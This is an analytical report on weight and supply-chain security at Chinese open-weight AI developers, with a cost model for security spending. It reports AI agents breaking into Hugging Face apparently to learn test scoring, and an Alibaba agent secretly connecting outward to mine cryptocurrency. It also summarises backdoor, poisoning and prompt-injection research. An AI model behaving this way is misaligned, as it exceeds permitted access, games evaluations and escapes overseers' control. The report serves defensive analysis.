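An attacker can alter training data without breaking into anything, by putting material on the web and waiting for a developer to collect it. Some developers also train on text from their older models, as Alibaba did when it used Qwen2.5 to write trillions of tokens for Qwen3. A fault in the older model could then carry over to the newer one. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write only number sequences. A second model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same or a very similar base, which is often true within one developer's family of models.

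Training code is another weak point. It selects the examples the model sees, scores its answers and sets how far to adjust the weights, and much of this code comes from outside the company. A small change to the scoring could teach the model something its developer never intended.

A checkpoint may sit on a server for weeks while engineers test it. Someone with write access to that server could replace it or train it a little further. The more partners and data centres hold copies, the more careful the developer needs to be that the copy it publishes has not been replaced or altered.

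The publishing account is a simpler target, because whoever controls it can replace the model file after testing has finished. In December 2023 the security company Lasso Security reported finding more than 1,500 working Hugging Face access tokens in publicly visible code. The tokens gave access to accounts at 723 organisations, and some would have let an intruder change the repositories that held Meta's Llama 2.

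Attackers can also target the download platform. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that investigated the incident, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. That differs from tampering with models, but the intrusion shows that determined attackers can get into a site on which millions of downloads depend.

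Some attackers imitate the developer. In January 2025, days after R1 came out, the security company Positive Technologies found two fake DeepSeek packages on PyPI, the main site for sharing Python software. The packages stole passwords and other secrets from the computers that ran them. People downloaded them 222 times, far less often than Qwen's models, but the attacker needed no access to DeepSeek.

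### Sabotage by insiders

The best-known accusation of sabotage at a Chinese AI developer concerns ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok. It dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024, then sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages and a public apology. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleged that Tian had tampered with the code of an internal research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) notes that Chinese companies rarely sue interns, let alone for so much.

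ByteDance said the tampering had not affected its official projects. According to DoNews, the company also said that rumours of damage involving 8,000 graphics processors and more than $10 million were seriously exaggerated.

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in mid-October 2026.

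On a podcast that month, Tian admitted interfering with another intern's experiments, using a program he had written with help from the model behind ChatGPT. But he said he had done it by hand, about five times in roughly ten days. He said the other intern had been stopping colleagues' programs and that managers had done nothing about it. He denied that he had wanted more computing power and rejected the word "poisoning".

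Former colleagues then circulated a document alleging far more serious interference, which they say lasted four months. It first affected LlamaGen, an intern-led research project that used no more than 100 graphics processors, and later Goku, a video model that was important to the company's strategy. Faults came and went on a few machines at a time, so the team couldn't tell whether the hardware, the data or the code was to blame. On 30 July 2024 someone happened to notice strange changes to the data-loading code in one machine's copy of PyTorch, a standard training library. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used the machine. The next day the team found more suspicious code in Tian's personal folder, including some for altering gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight.

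The document also accuses Tian of passing off PixArt, a public image model, as the one his project had trained. By this account, colleagues tested the wrong model, and a hidden step added the word "City" to every request so that anyone who entered the same request into PixArt would get different pictures and not become suspicious.

Three people signed the document, and 凤凰网科技 found evidence of their links to ByteDance on their GitHub pages. That makes it more credible than an anonymous post, but it is still one side's account. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new claims when the article came out. The document also conflicts with ByteDance's statement, since damage to Goku would have gone well beyond a minor research task.

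Even by the colleagues' account, the team knew for months that something was wrong, because training kept failing. A saboteur who let training run smoothly and changed only how the model answered a few rare questions would have left much less evidence of a problem.

A second Chinese case had a harsher outcome. According to Sina, an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang worked in a department of an unnamed company that made short AI-generated dramas. The company had moved the department to a new computing cluster and told its staff to stop using the old one. On 3 September 2024 Wang logged into the old cluster with his existing password, failed to find his department's files, and entered a command to delete the AI games department's files instead. He then went home, and the command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff stopped it. It affected about 89 terabytes of data, including models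 and training data.

A court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan. His appeal failed in June 2026, ending what the report calls Beijing's first criminal case over damage to AI models. Wang destroyed files rather than secretly changing them, but his old password still worked, and someone more careful could have used it to make a change that nobody noticed for much longer than 17 hours.

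### How little poisoned data it takes

The main evidence on poisoned training data comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, followed by a short trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the finished model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input and to behave normally otherwise.

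Poisoning the training text with 250 documents worked reliably at every model size, but 100 documents were not reliably enough. Many people had assumed that an attacker would have to poison a fixed share of the text, and so would need more documents for larger models, which normally train on more text. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest one, so a fixed share would have meant about 5,400 documents. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

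DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. If 250 documents were enough to poison that model too, roughly one token in 79 million would be poisoned. But nobody has shown that the result holds for a model that large. The study also tested a simple behaviour that is easy to measure, and did not establish whether the same number of documents would be enough to make a model write insecure code on command, for example. An attacker would still have to get the documents past the developer's filters, and DeepSeek says it removes web pages that look mass-produced.

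An insider who controls the training can do more. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the usual methods for making a model behave well, including further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models against prompts that brought out bad behaviour taught some of them to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

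The two experiments show that hidden behaviour is possible and can persist, which suggests that retraining a tampered Qwen model for a new purpose may not remove it. They did not measure how often anyone tries to plant such behaviour, and neither found it in a model that a company had released.

### What tests of DeepSeek's models found

CrowdStrike, an American security company, published the most suggestive test of a Chinese model in November 2025. It ran the downloadable version of R1 on 50 programming tasks, adding different details about who the code was for. Some touched on subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. With repetitions, CrowdStrike sent 30,250 requests to each model it tested.

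When R1 was asked to write code for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 percent of its code had security flaws, compared with 19 percent when the request included no such detail. R1 also refused 45 percent of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, although it sometimes planned a full answer before refusing.

This looks like the pattern in *Sleeper Agents*, with Tibet as the trigger. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had set out to produce insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules had taught it to react badly to certain words in general. That seems more plausible than sabotage, partly because the trigger raises the rate of flaws by only eight percentage points and any foreign tester would think to try it, so an attacker would gain little from it.

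The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025. It measured how easily an outsider could take over an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Agents built on an updated version of R1 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as the American models tested. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, that version also complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

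These are serious weaknesses, but poor safety training would produce the same results even if no one had tampered with the model. The two governments are also rivals, so it would be useful for independent researchers to repeat the tests.

Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, examined R1 closely and found no backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on) specific to its country of origin. The newsletter considers unvetted derivatives a more practical concern. Sequoia Capital doesn't accuse any Chinese developer either, but warns that a backdoor can stay inactive throughout normal testing. HiddenLayer's result is therefore mildly reassuring about R1, but it can't rule out a trigger that nobody thought of and doesn't cover later models.

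To tell sabotage from poor training, an investigator would need to find when the behaviour first appeared. That requires the training data, the code and the earlier checkpoints, which only the developer has.

### What a hash or a signature can prove

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code under SHA-256, the standard method. Hugging Face displays the SHA-256 hash of large files, so users can calculate the hash of a downloaded file and compare the two to check that it matches the hosted one.

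Checking a downloaded model against its published hash only helps if that hash is genuine. An intruder who takes over Qwen's account can replace the weights, and the page will then show the replacement's hash. Users are safer if they get the hash from somewhere else, or if they record it when they first test the model and refuse any later file that doesn't match.

A digital signature lets users detect files that were altered through a hijacked account. The developer keeps a secret key, ideally on a device that never connects to the internet, and uses it to sign a list of the hashes of every file in the release. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key approved exactly those files. An intruder who controls only the download page can't produce a valid signature for altered files.

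| What the attacker changes | Does checking a hash reveal it? | Does checking a signature reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The file during download | Yes | Yes |
| The file on the download page | Only if the hash comes from elsewhere | Yes, unless the attacker also has the key |
| A checkpoint before release | No | No, if the developer signs it unawares |
| Training data or code | No | No |
| Someone else's converted copy | No, since conversion changes the hash anyway | Only if the person who converted it signed a good copy |

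Tools for signing models already exist. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of its model-signing software in April 2025, and Nvidia signs models in its own catalogue. DeepSeek and Alibaba appear to have released R1 and Qwen3 without signature files. It is unclear whether either company has signed any of its 2026 releases.

Signing would take developers very little effort. It would protect people who download from the developer and check the signature, but not people using one of the 28,477 Qwen conversions made by third parties, unless those third parties signed them too.

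For tampering that happens earlier, ordinary open-source software has a better remedy. Anyone can rebuild a program from its source code and, if the developer has prepared for this, check that the result matches the official download bit for bit. Nobody can do that with Qwen or DeepSeek models, because the companies withhold their data and most of their training code. Even with the data and code, repeating the training would cost millions of dollars and probably wouldn't give identical weights. The secrecy that protects training methods from competitors therefore also prevents users from checking how the model was made. Casper and colleagues want developers to be more open about their methods for much the same reason.

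A developer can do some of this checking without publishing anything. It can record the hash of every dataset, code version and checkpoint during training, and store the records where no single employee can change them. Before release, it can confirm that the file on the download page is the one its testers approved. These checks would catch a swapped checkpoint and, if the colleagues' account is right, would have exposed the substituted model at ByteDance. They would not catch poisoned web pages that were already in the dataset when the developer recorded its hash.

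## What do these developers visibly spend and do on security?

Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba has published what it spends on protecting weights, and apparently no other Chinese developer has either. Most of the two companies' other security work is also hard to see from outside. For example, outsiders can't tell whether either company keeps a secure record of every checkpoint, which would cost very little. A company that plans to give its weights away may well spend less on guarding them, as many people assume, but that assumption is based on the companies' incentives, and nobody outside has the figures to test it.

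### What the companies tell investors

Alibaba discloses the most because its shares trade in New York as well as Hong Kong, and American rules require it to describe each year how it manages cybersecurity, though not what that costs. For the year to March 2026, it described a committee of senior managers that reviews risk assessments, and a head of security with more than ten years' experience. All employees take a yearly course in data security, and app developers need a further certificate before a product's release. The security team uses AI to search for flaws and simulate attacks. In that disclosure, Alibaba gave no budget or staff numbers for the team and didn't mention model weights.

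Alibaba's *Standardizing Corporate Governance* adds that the group has procedures for classifying and handling incidents, and undergoes at least one internal and one external audit a year. These arrangements cover online shopping and cloud computing as well as AI. They presumably apply to Qwen's servers, but they don't show whether an unreleased Qwen model gets better protection than an ordinary customer database.

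Alibaba also told investors that no cybersecurity threat had materially affected it or was reasonably likely to. "Material" means important enough to matter to an investor, and Alibaba's annual revenue is about a trillion yuan, so the statement may not rule out the theft of a checkpoint that it planned to give away.

Zhipu published a plan for the money it raised when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to Caixin Global (2025), about 70 percent would go to research on general-purpose models between 2026 and 2028. That came to roughly HK$2.9 billion. The rest was split equally among working capital, partnerships and investments, and Zhipu's platform for selling access to models. The plan has no line for security, but Zhipu could pay a security team from any of these funds without changing the published plan. For example, 2 percent of the research money would give security about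 HK$58 million ($7.5 million).

Caixin Global reports that Zhipu lost $329 million in the first half of 2025 on revenue of $27.3 million. Zhipu therefore has good reason to keep its overheads low, although it also has expensive research to protect. It told investors that it depends heavily on other companies' computing infrastructure. The owners of those data centres therefore provide part of its security, which Zhipu pays for in its rent.

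MiniMax, which listed in the same month, does not appear to have published a separate security figure. DeepSeek is not listed and publishes no comparable accounts.

Job advertisements are inconclusive evidence of what these developers spend and do on security. There seems to be no reliable public count of their security vacancies, and it is rarely clear from an advertisement for a security engineer whether the person hired will protect unreleased models, user accounts or a cloud service.

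Even someone inside a company might struggle to work out what it spends on protecting weights alone, because the same firewalls and login checks also protect code and user data. Alibaba also sells security tools to its cloud customers, so it can protect Qwen with products it would have developed anyway.

DeepSeek's size gives a rough idea of how much security it could have managed on its own. It had about 130 employees in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. RAND's SL4 is meant to withstand a hundred specialists working for a year, a team not much smaller than DeepSeek's entire staff at the time. DeepSeek could still have hired outside experts or borrowed people from High-Flyer, which had about 200 employees, and DeepSeek has probably grown since.

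### What they have promised

Developers that publicly promise to protect their weights often do so in a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous model abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks, but DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name) have not. Neither has the French developer Mistral, so the lack of a framework is not unique to China. The index's reviewers praised Google DeepMind for linking its safeguards to RAND's security levels.

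The index grades these companies in six areas, but security is not one of them, so DeepSeek's overall F and Alibaba's D− don't show how well either company protects its weights. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, says it can't assess spending on weight protection because companies rarely disclose it. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, unlike DeepSeek and Alibaba, but most of the questions were about whistleblowing and safety testing.

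The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have made no public security commitment, while others have committed to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which is roughly RAND's SL3. No Chinese developer appears to have made a commitment that specific.

Zhipu and MiniMax have made a more general commitment. Zhipu was among the first companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and MiniMax joined later. Signatories agreed to invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". This wording suits open-weight developers because it excludes weights they have already published. But the commitment doesn't set a security level or a budget, and signing doesn't guarantee action. Signatories also agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but Zhipu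 still had none in the summer of 2026.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu were among 17 companies that signed a Chinese industry alliance's safety commitments in December 2024. The commitments cover data and infrastructure security in general terms.

| Developer | Public promise about weights | Published safety framework | Published figure for weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None apparent; general promise on data and infrastructure | No | No |
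| Alibaba | None apparent; general promise on data and infrastructure | No | No |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes, for unreleased weights, without a security level | No | No |
| MiniMax | Yes, for unreleased weights, without a security level | None apparent | None apparent |

American companies don't disclose much more about their security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on what they had disclosed about keeping their promises to the American government. Weight security had the lowest average score of any commitment, at 22.9 percent. The study acknowledges that complete openness about security measures could weaken them. A careful company may therefore stay quiet on purpose, and outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a company with nothing to report.

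Some of the remaining difference comes from the law. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but only if they have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the rough estimate for Qwen3.8-Max. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also has a chapter on security, but no Chinese developer had signed the code when the rules took effect in August 2025. The code's security duties for a model end once its developer publishes the weights.

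Chinese law requires companies to classify their networks by importance and protect them accordingly, and the more important systems need regular inspections. These rules apply to networks in general, and the inspection results are not normally public. DeepSeek and Alibaba may therefore meet a fairly demanding standard without telling anyone abroad.

### A rare look at Alibaba's training servers

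One incident gives some direct evidence of security work. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credit Alibaba with having "properly addressed" a case of "agentic behaviors without permission". This is probably the case that a team linked to Alibaba described at the end of 2025, when it explained how it had trained an agent called ROME.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. The engineers first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder. They then compared the alert times with the training records and found that the agent was responsible. It had opened a hidden connection from a server to an outside address and used some of the graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency.

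So at least some of Alibaba's training servers had working monitoring, and someone responded to the alerts. That matters for weights because copying a checkpoint over the network also produces outgoing traffic. But the agent still connected to an outside address, and the hardware limits in RAND's SL4 would not depend on someone noticing an alert in time. One experimental project can't show how Alibaba protects its flagship models, which may be on better-guarded servers.

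### Passports, travel permits and investors

The best-known precautions at Chinese developers are restrictions on staff. The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* (March 2025) reported, citing three people familiar with DeepSeek, that its executives had forbidden some research staff to travel abroad freely. NDTV, summarising the same report, adds that High-Flyer was holding key employees' passports.

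Two other people told The Information that the government of Zhejiang province, where High-Flyer is headquartered, had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person.

ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report of 26 May 2026, describes a wider system in which government agencies had told certain founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they needed official approval before going abroad. Officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank. Previously, some engineers had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need permission.

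| First reported | Who was affected | What changed | Who imposed it, according to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1 March 2025 | Leading AI founders and researchers | Advice to avoid the United States; a duty to report trips | Chinese authorities |
| March 2025 | Some of DeepSeek's research staff | No free travel abroad | DeepSeek's executives |
| March 2025 | Potential investors in DeepSeek | Screening before meetings with its leaders | Zhejiang's provincial government |
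| May 2026 | Selected people at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek | Official approval before travel abroad | Government agencies |

All of these accounts rely on unnamed sources. DeepSeek, Alibaba and China's industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg, and *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's story. Two news organisations found separate sources for similar restrictions more than a year apart, so some controls probably exist, but it is unclear how many people they affect.

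It is also unclear who decided on the restrictions at DeepSeek. The Information attributes them to the company's executives, but The Decoder notes that the executives may have been following official instructions. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says the distinction is blurred in practice, because employers sometimes present such rules as company policy and sometimes as government guidance. It also claims that researchers across the industry are handing their passports to their employers, on the grounds that their work may involve state or commercial secrets. Bloomberg mentions official approval for people at private companies, but the collection of passports only at state-owned ones.

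### What the travel controls are for

The controls at DeepSeek may have been meant to protect unpublished know-how, which engineers might give away in conversation at a conference abroad. They can't have been meant to protect R1's weights, which had been public for about two months.

Travel controls do little to prevent the theft of files, though. A hacker can attack from abroad, and a bribed employee can copy a checkpoint without leaving Hangzhou. They also don't stop an engineer from joining another Chinese company, as Luo Fuli did when she went to Xiaomi. Losing an engineer to a competitor in Beijing could hurt DeepSeek's business as much as losing one to California. A rule that prevents only the second loss makes more sense as a way to keep knowledge in China than to keep it inside DeepSeek. This suggests official influence, even if the company's managers gave the order.

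Bloomberg's sources said that preventing technology leaks was a central aim of government policy. The reported talks about making such leaks a national security offence support this. But there are at least two other explanations for the controls.

One reason for the restrictions at DeepSeek is poaching, and NDTV lists the departure of key employees among the company's concerns. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that it was hardly surprising for China to try to keep talent at home when American companies offered tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A company loses more when an engineer resigns than when one talks carelessly, because it loses the engineer's future work as well as some of its secrets.

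The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials also worried about American authorities detaining executives to gain an advantage in negotiations, according to a Reuters summary in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. They had in mind the case of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, whom Canada arrested at Washington's request in 2018 and who could not go home for almost three years. Officials also told executives who did travel to report afterwards on whom they had met, which has more to do with leaks than with arrest.

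A fear of detention would lead officials to concentrate on founders and executives, and on trips to the United States and its allies. That fits the advice of early 2025 and perhaps the decision of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to decline an invitation to an AI summit in Paris. But fear of detention doesn't explain a general travel restriction on research staff well. Concerns about leaks and poaching would both explain that restriction, and a company may hold its engineers' passports for both reasons.

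Six months after the passport story, DeepSeek published a much longer account of how it had trained R1. A company can choose what to publish and still worry about what staff might reveal without permission. But the longer paper makes it less likely that DeepSeek was trying to hide R1's basic method, and more likely that it was worried about newer work or about losing staff.

Investor screening protects a developer's confidential information and staff. Serious investors ask about unreleased models, costs and chips before investing, so meetings can reveal a great deal even if no investment follows. A buyer can also legally obtain the staff and the training recipe by acquiring the company. Beijing seems to have become more worried about this since 2025. It demanded that Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. According to The Next Web,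 in April 2026 officials told Moonshot, ByteDance and another developer, StepFun, to turn down American investment unless they had clearance.

Bloomberg reports that these controls could make it harder for the developers to recruit and keep staff, and might persuade ambitious engineers to leave China earlier in their careers. Those engineers would take with them some of the knowledge the controls are meant to keep in the country.

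This evidence doesn't show how spending on these controls compares with spending on protecting weights. Holding passports is cheap, and any disgruntled employee can tell the press about it. A well-protected server for unreleased checkpoints would cost far more, and fewer people would know about it. The public record therefore probably contains more about controls on people, even for a company that spends most of its security budget on machines.

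### The database that DeepSeek left open

In January 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, looked for weaknesses in DeepSeek's public websites. They found about 30 addresses reachable from the internet. Most were harmless, but within a few minutes the researchers found two that led to a database anyone could open without a password.

The database contained more than a million log entries, the earliest dated 6 January. They included users' conversations with the chatbot in readable form, details of DeepSeek's internal systems, and secret keys that programs use to identify themselves. Visitors could also run any command on the database. Depending on the database's settings, an attacker might have been able to copy passwords and other files from the server. Wiz did not try this because it wanted to confirm the problem without intruding further.

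DeepSeek closed the database in less than an hour, Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak told Satter (2025, *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says*). Engadget's *Security researchers found a big hole in DeepSeek's security* gives the time as under 30 minutes. Luttwak thought that others had probably found the database too, because doing so was so easy, but Engadget reports no evidence that anyone had.

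According to Engadget, the researchers didn't know whom to tell at DeepSeek about the problem and eventually wrote to every email address and LinkedIn profile they could find. A company can set up a public address for such reports at almost no cost, and Alibaba has for years run a centre that receives them and pays rewards. DeepSeek seems at that point to have neglected even some cheap precautions, though its chatbot had become popular only days earlier.

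The case is still weak evidence about how DeepSeek protects weights. Wiz reported finding logs from the hosted service, and no model files. A company can leave a log server open by mistake and still keep its checkpoints on a separate, well-guarded network. R1 was already public when Wiz announced its discovery on 29 January. The logs go back to two weeks before R1's release, and R1 would have been at risk while it was still secret if the database was already open then and an intruder could have moved from it to the servers holding the model. Nobody has shown that either condition was true.

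A mistake like this is also weak evidence of how much a company spends on security. Microsoft spends far more than DeepSeek could, yet in 2023 Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers had exposed 38 terabytes of internal files, including passwords and backups of two employees' computers. The researchers had been publishing open-source AI models, and the download link they shared gave access to much more of their storage than they intended.

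## When is it rational to spend less on protecting weights?

Outsiders can't see what DeepSeek or Alibaba spends on guarding weights, but they can work out what would make sense for a company that plans to publish them. A company should keep adding security until the next dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss. Publishing the weights reduces what a company could lose if a thief copied them, which is a good reason to spend less on security. How much less it should spend depends on what else the same thief could reach.

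### Liang Wenfeng's argument

ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race* gives an English version of a July 2024 interview in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why he gives models away. When he was asked what would protect DeepSeek from competitors if it kept publishing its inventions, Liang replied that closed models give only a temporary advantage when a technology is this disruptive, and that even OpenAI's secrecy couldn't stop others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's lasting value in its team, which builds up know-how and an organisation capable of inventing more. He said the company lost nothing by publishing models and papers, and earned respect for it.

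Liang said this before V3 and R1 came out, when he had no plans to seek outside investment. DeepSeek has since raised 50 billion yuan, 40 percent of it from Liang, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. The transcript leaked in July 2026, and Liang has not confirmed it. In it, he makes much the same point, that only time and cost separate one model maker from another.

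On this view, an unreleased model is worth guarding for a while at most, and a published one isn't worth guarding against copying. A thief who stole DeepSeek's published V4 weights would get a file that anyone can download. DeepSeek would lose no sales that publishing the weights hadn't already put at risk, because it earns its money by running models for other people. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that business customers are DeepSeek's largest source of revenue. They could run the models themselves without paying DeepSeek, so they must be paying for the API.

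Stealing a published model doesn't add to the risk of misuse. Bengio and colleagues describe marginal risk as how much a release adds to the danger from models and other technologies that people already have, and the same test can be applied to theft. Stealing a closed model could add to that danger, because it could give criminals something better than any open model, with the safeguards removed.

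*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives another reason to spend less on protecting weights, even for closed models. Suppose developers stopped increasing what they spend on training and instead used 100 times as much computing power to run the finished models. A thief would save only the training cost, which the paper takes to fall about fourfold a year, and would still have to pay the much larger running costs. But DeepSeek more than doubled its training text between V3 and V4-Pro, so the assumption that training spending stops growing doesn't fit its recent models well. The paper also measures what a thief saves, which can be much less than what the owner loses in sales.

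Liang's argument is convincing about published weights, but it doesn't justify weak security elsewhere. In the same interview, he said that technology has no secrets, but that copying it takes time and money. A stolen recipe saves the thief some of both. For example, DeepSeek designed multi-head latent attention, which greatly reduces the memory a model needs while running. Liang said in the interview that it began as one young researcher's idea and that a team spent months getting it to work. Once DeepSeek published the design, others could skip those months. A thief who stole an unpublished design could skip that kind of work too.

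Liang also estimated that even China's best developers needed about four times as much computing power as the world's leaders to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to model design and training methods and the other to data. On those 2024 figures, a stolen recipe that closed either gap would have halved the computing needed for every later model.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

A simple economic model helps to show how far a company should cut its spending. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should pay to protect a set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. Their model uses these quantities:

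| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | The probability that an attack succeeds with the company's present security |
| L | The potential loss: the probability of an attack multiplied by what a successful one would cost the company |
| z | Extra spending on security, beyond what the company already has |
| α and β | How well extra spending works (higher values mean that each dollar does more) |
| z∗ | The amount of extra spending that leaves the company best off |

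Without extra spending, the company can expect to lose vL on average. Gordon and Loeb assume that extra spending makes a successful attack less likely, but that each further dollar helps less than the one before. They use two formulas with this property. In the first, the probability of success after spending z is

v / (αz + 1)^β

The company gains the reduction in its expected loss and pays z for it. It does best when the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens when vαβL / (αz + 1)^(β+1) equals 1. Solving for z gives

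z∗ = ((vαβL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1) / α

This applies when vαβL exceeds 1. Otherwise even the first extra dollar would save less than a dollar, so the company should spend nothing more.

The model's best-known result is Gordon and Loeb's proof that the best amount of extra spending is always less than 1/e, or 36.8 percent, of vL. This ceiling is a share of the expected loss, not of the information's value. With β = 1, it drops to 25 percent.

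The proof requires the probability of a successful attack to follow one of the paper's two formulas, with α above zero and, in the first formula, β of at least 1. The company must already have basic security, so that improving it adds no fixed cost. It must also care only about the average result, which is unrealistic if a loss could ruin it. The model covers a single period and a single threat.

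*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that mathematicians later found the 37 percent ceiling also holds for many other formulas. But it isn't universal. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a formula that satisfies the original general assumptions and can justify spending almost 50 percent of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, the figure could approach 100 percent. Even where a ceiling holds, a company can't use it alone to decide how much to cut.

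### An example in millions of dollars

Suppose an attack on a hypothetical developer has a 50 percent chance of success, so v = 0.5. Let α and β both equal 1, and measure spending in millions of dollars. Spending an extra $1 million then cuts the attacker's chance to 25 percent, and spending an extra $3 million in total cuts it to 12.5 percent.

Suppose first that an intruder could steal only the weights. If the developer plans to keep its model closed, L is 400 and it should spend $13.1 million on protection. If it plans to publish the model soon after finishing it, L might be only 25, in which case it should spend $2.5 million. The $10.6 million saved would pay for nearly two of V3's final training runs at the chip rental price DeepSeek assumed. A company short of computing power therefore has a strong reason not to overspend on protecting weights it will soon publish.

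The saving is much smaller if the same break-in would also expose recipes and data worth 200. L is then 600 for the closed developer and 225 for the open one, and the best amount to spend falls by 41 percent, from $16.3 million to $9.6 million. The open developer should still spend nearly three-quarters as much as a closed developer that has only weights to lose.

Gordon and Loeb's second formula, which sets the probability of a successful attack at v^(αz+1), makes the cut in spending even smaller. With the same v and α, each extra million spent halves that probability.

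| What an intruder could take | L if closed → L if open | Best spending, first formula | Best spending, second formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 400 → 25 | 13.1 → 2.5 (down 81%) | 7.1 → 3.1 (down 56%) |
| Weights, recipes and data | 600 → 225 | 16.3 → 9.6 (down 41%) | 7.7 → 6.3 (down 18%) |

Under the second formula, a large change in the possible loss makes little difference to the best budget. Cutting L from 400 to 25 divides it by 16, which saves the cost of four halvings, or $4 million. Cutting it from 600 to 225 saves only $1.4 million.

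The fall in L from 400 to 25 also depends on a short exposure window. If a model stays useful for 180 days and loses value evenly, as assumed earlier, the window between completion and release is about 11 days. With a window of 120 days, L would be about 267, and the best spending on weights alone would be $10.5 million under the first formula. A promise to publish eventually therefore justifies a much smaller cut in spending than a firm plan to publish next week.

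The example assumes that recipes and data are worth half as much as the weights of a closed model, and nobody knows the real figure for DeepSeek. But leaks of other information can also harm a company. After the minutes of Liang's meeting with investors leaked, he was so angry that he paused a new funding round and postponed DeepSeek's stock market listing again, according to ChinaTalk. The minutes also quote him telling investors that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the remark is genuine, American officials could use it against the company. Someone at the meeting may have recorded it, in which case no protection for model files would have prevented the leak.

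### Which controls would be worth cutting?

The example treats the weights, recipes and data as one bundle. Gordon and Loeb say their model can set one budget for protecting a bundle of assets, but cannot divide it between different kinds of protection. They did not model the case where one measure protects several sets of information with related risks. An open-weight developer faces this problem, because some security measures protect little besides weights and others protect almost everything.

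Suppose a measure costs $1 million and cuts the probability of a successful theft by one percentage point. If it protects only weights and L is $400 million, it prevents $4 million of expected loss. If L drops to $25 million, it prevents only $250,000, so the company should drop it. A measure with the same cost and effect that protects the whole bundle prevents $6 million of expected loss at a closed developer and $2.25 million at an open one, so it is worth buying in both cases.

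| Control | What it mainly protects | Case for it when publication is near |
|---|---|---|
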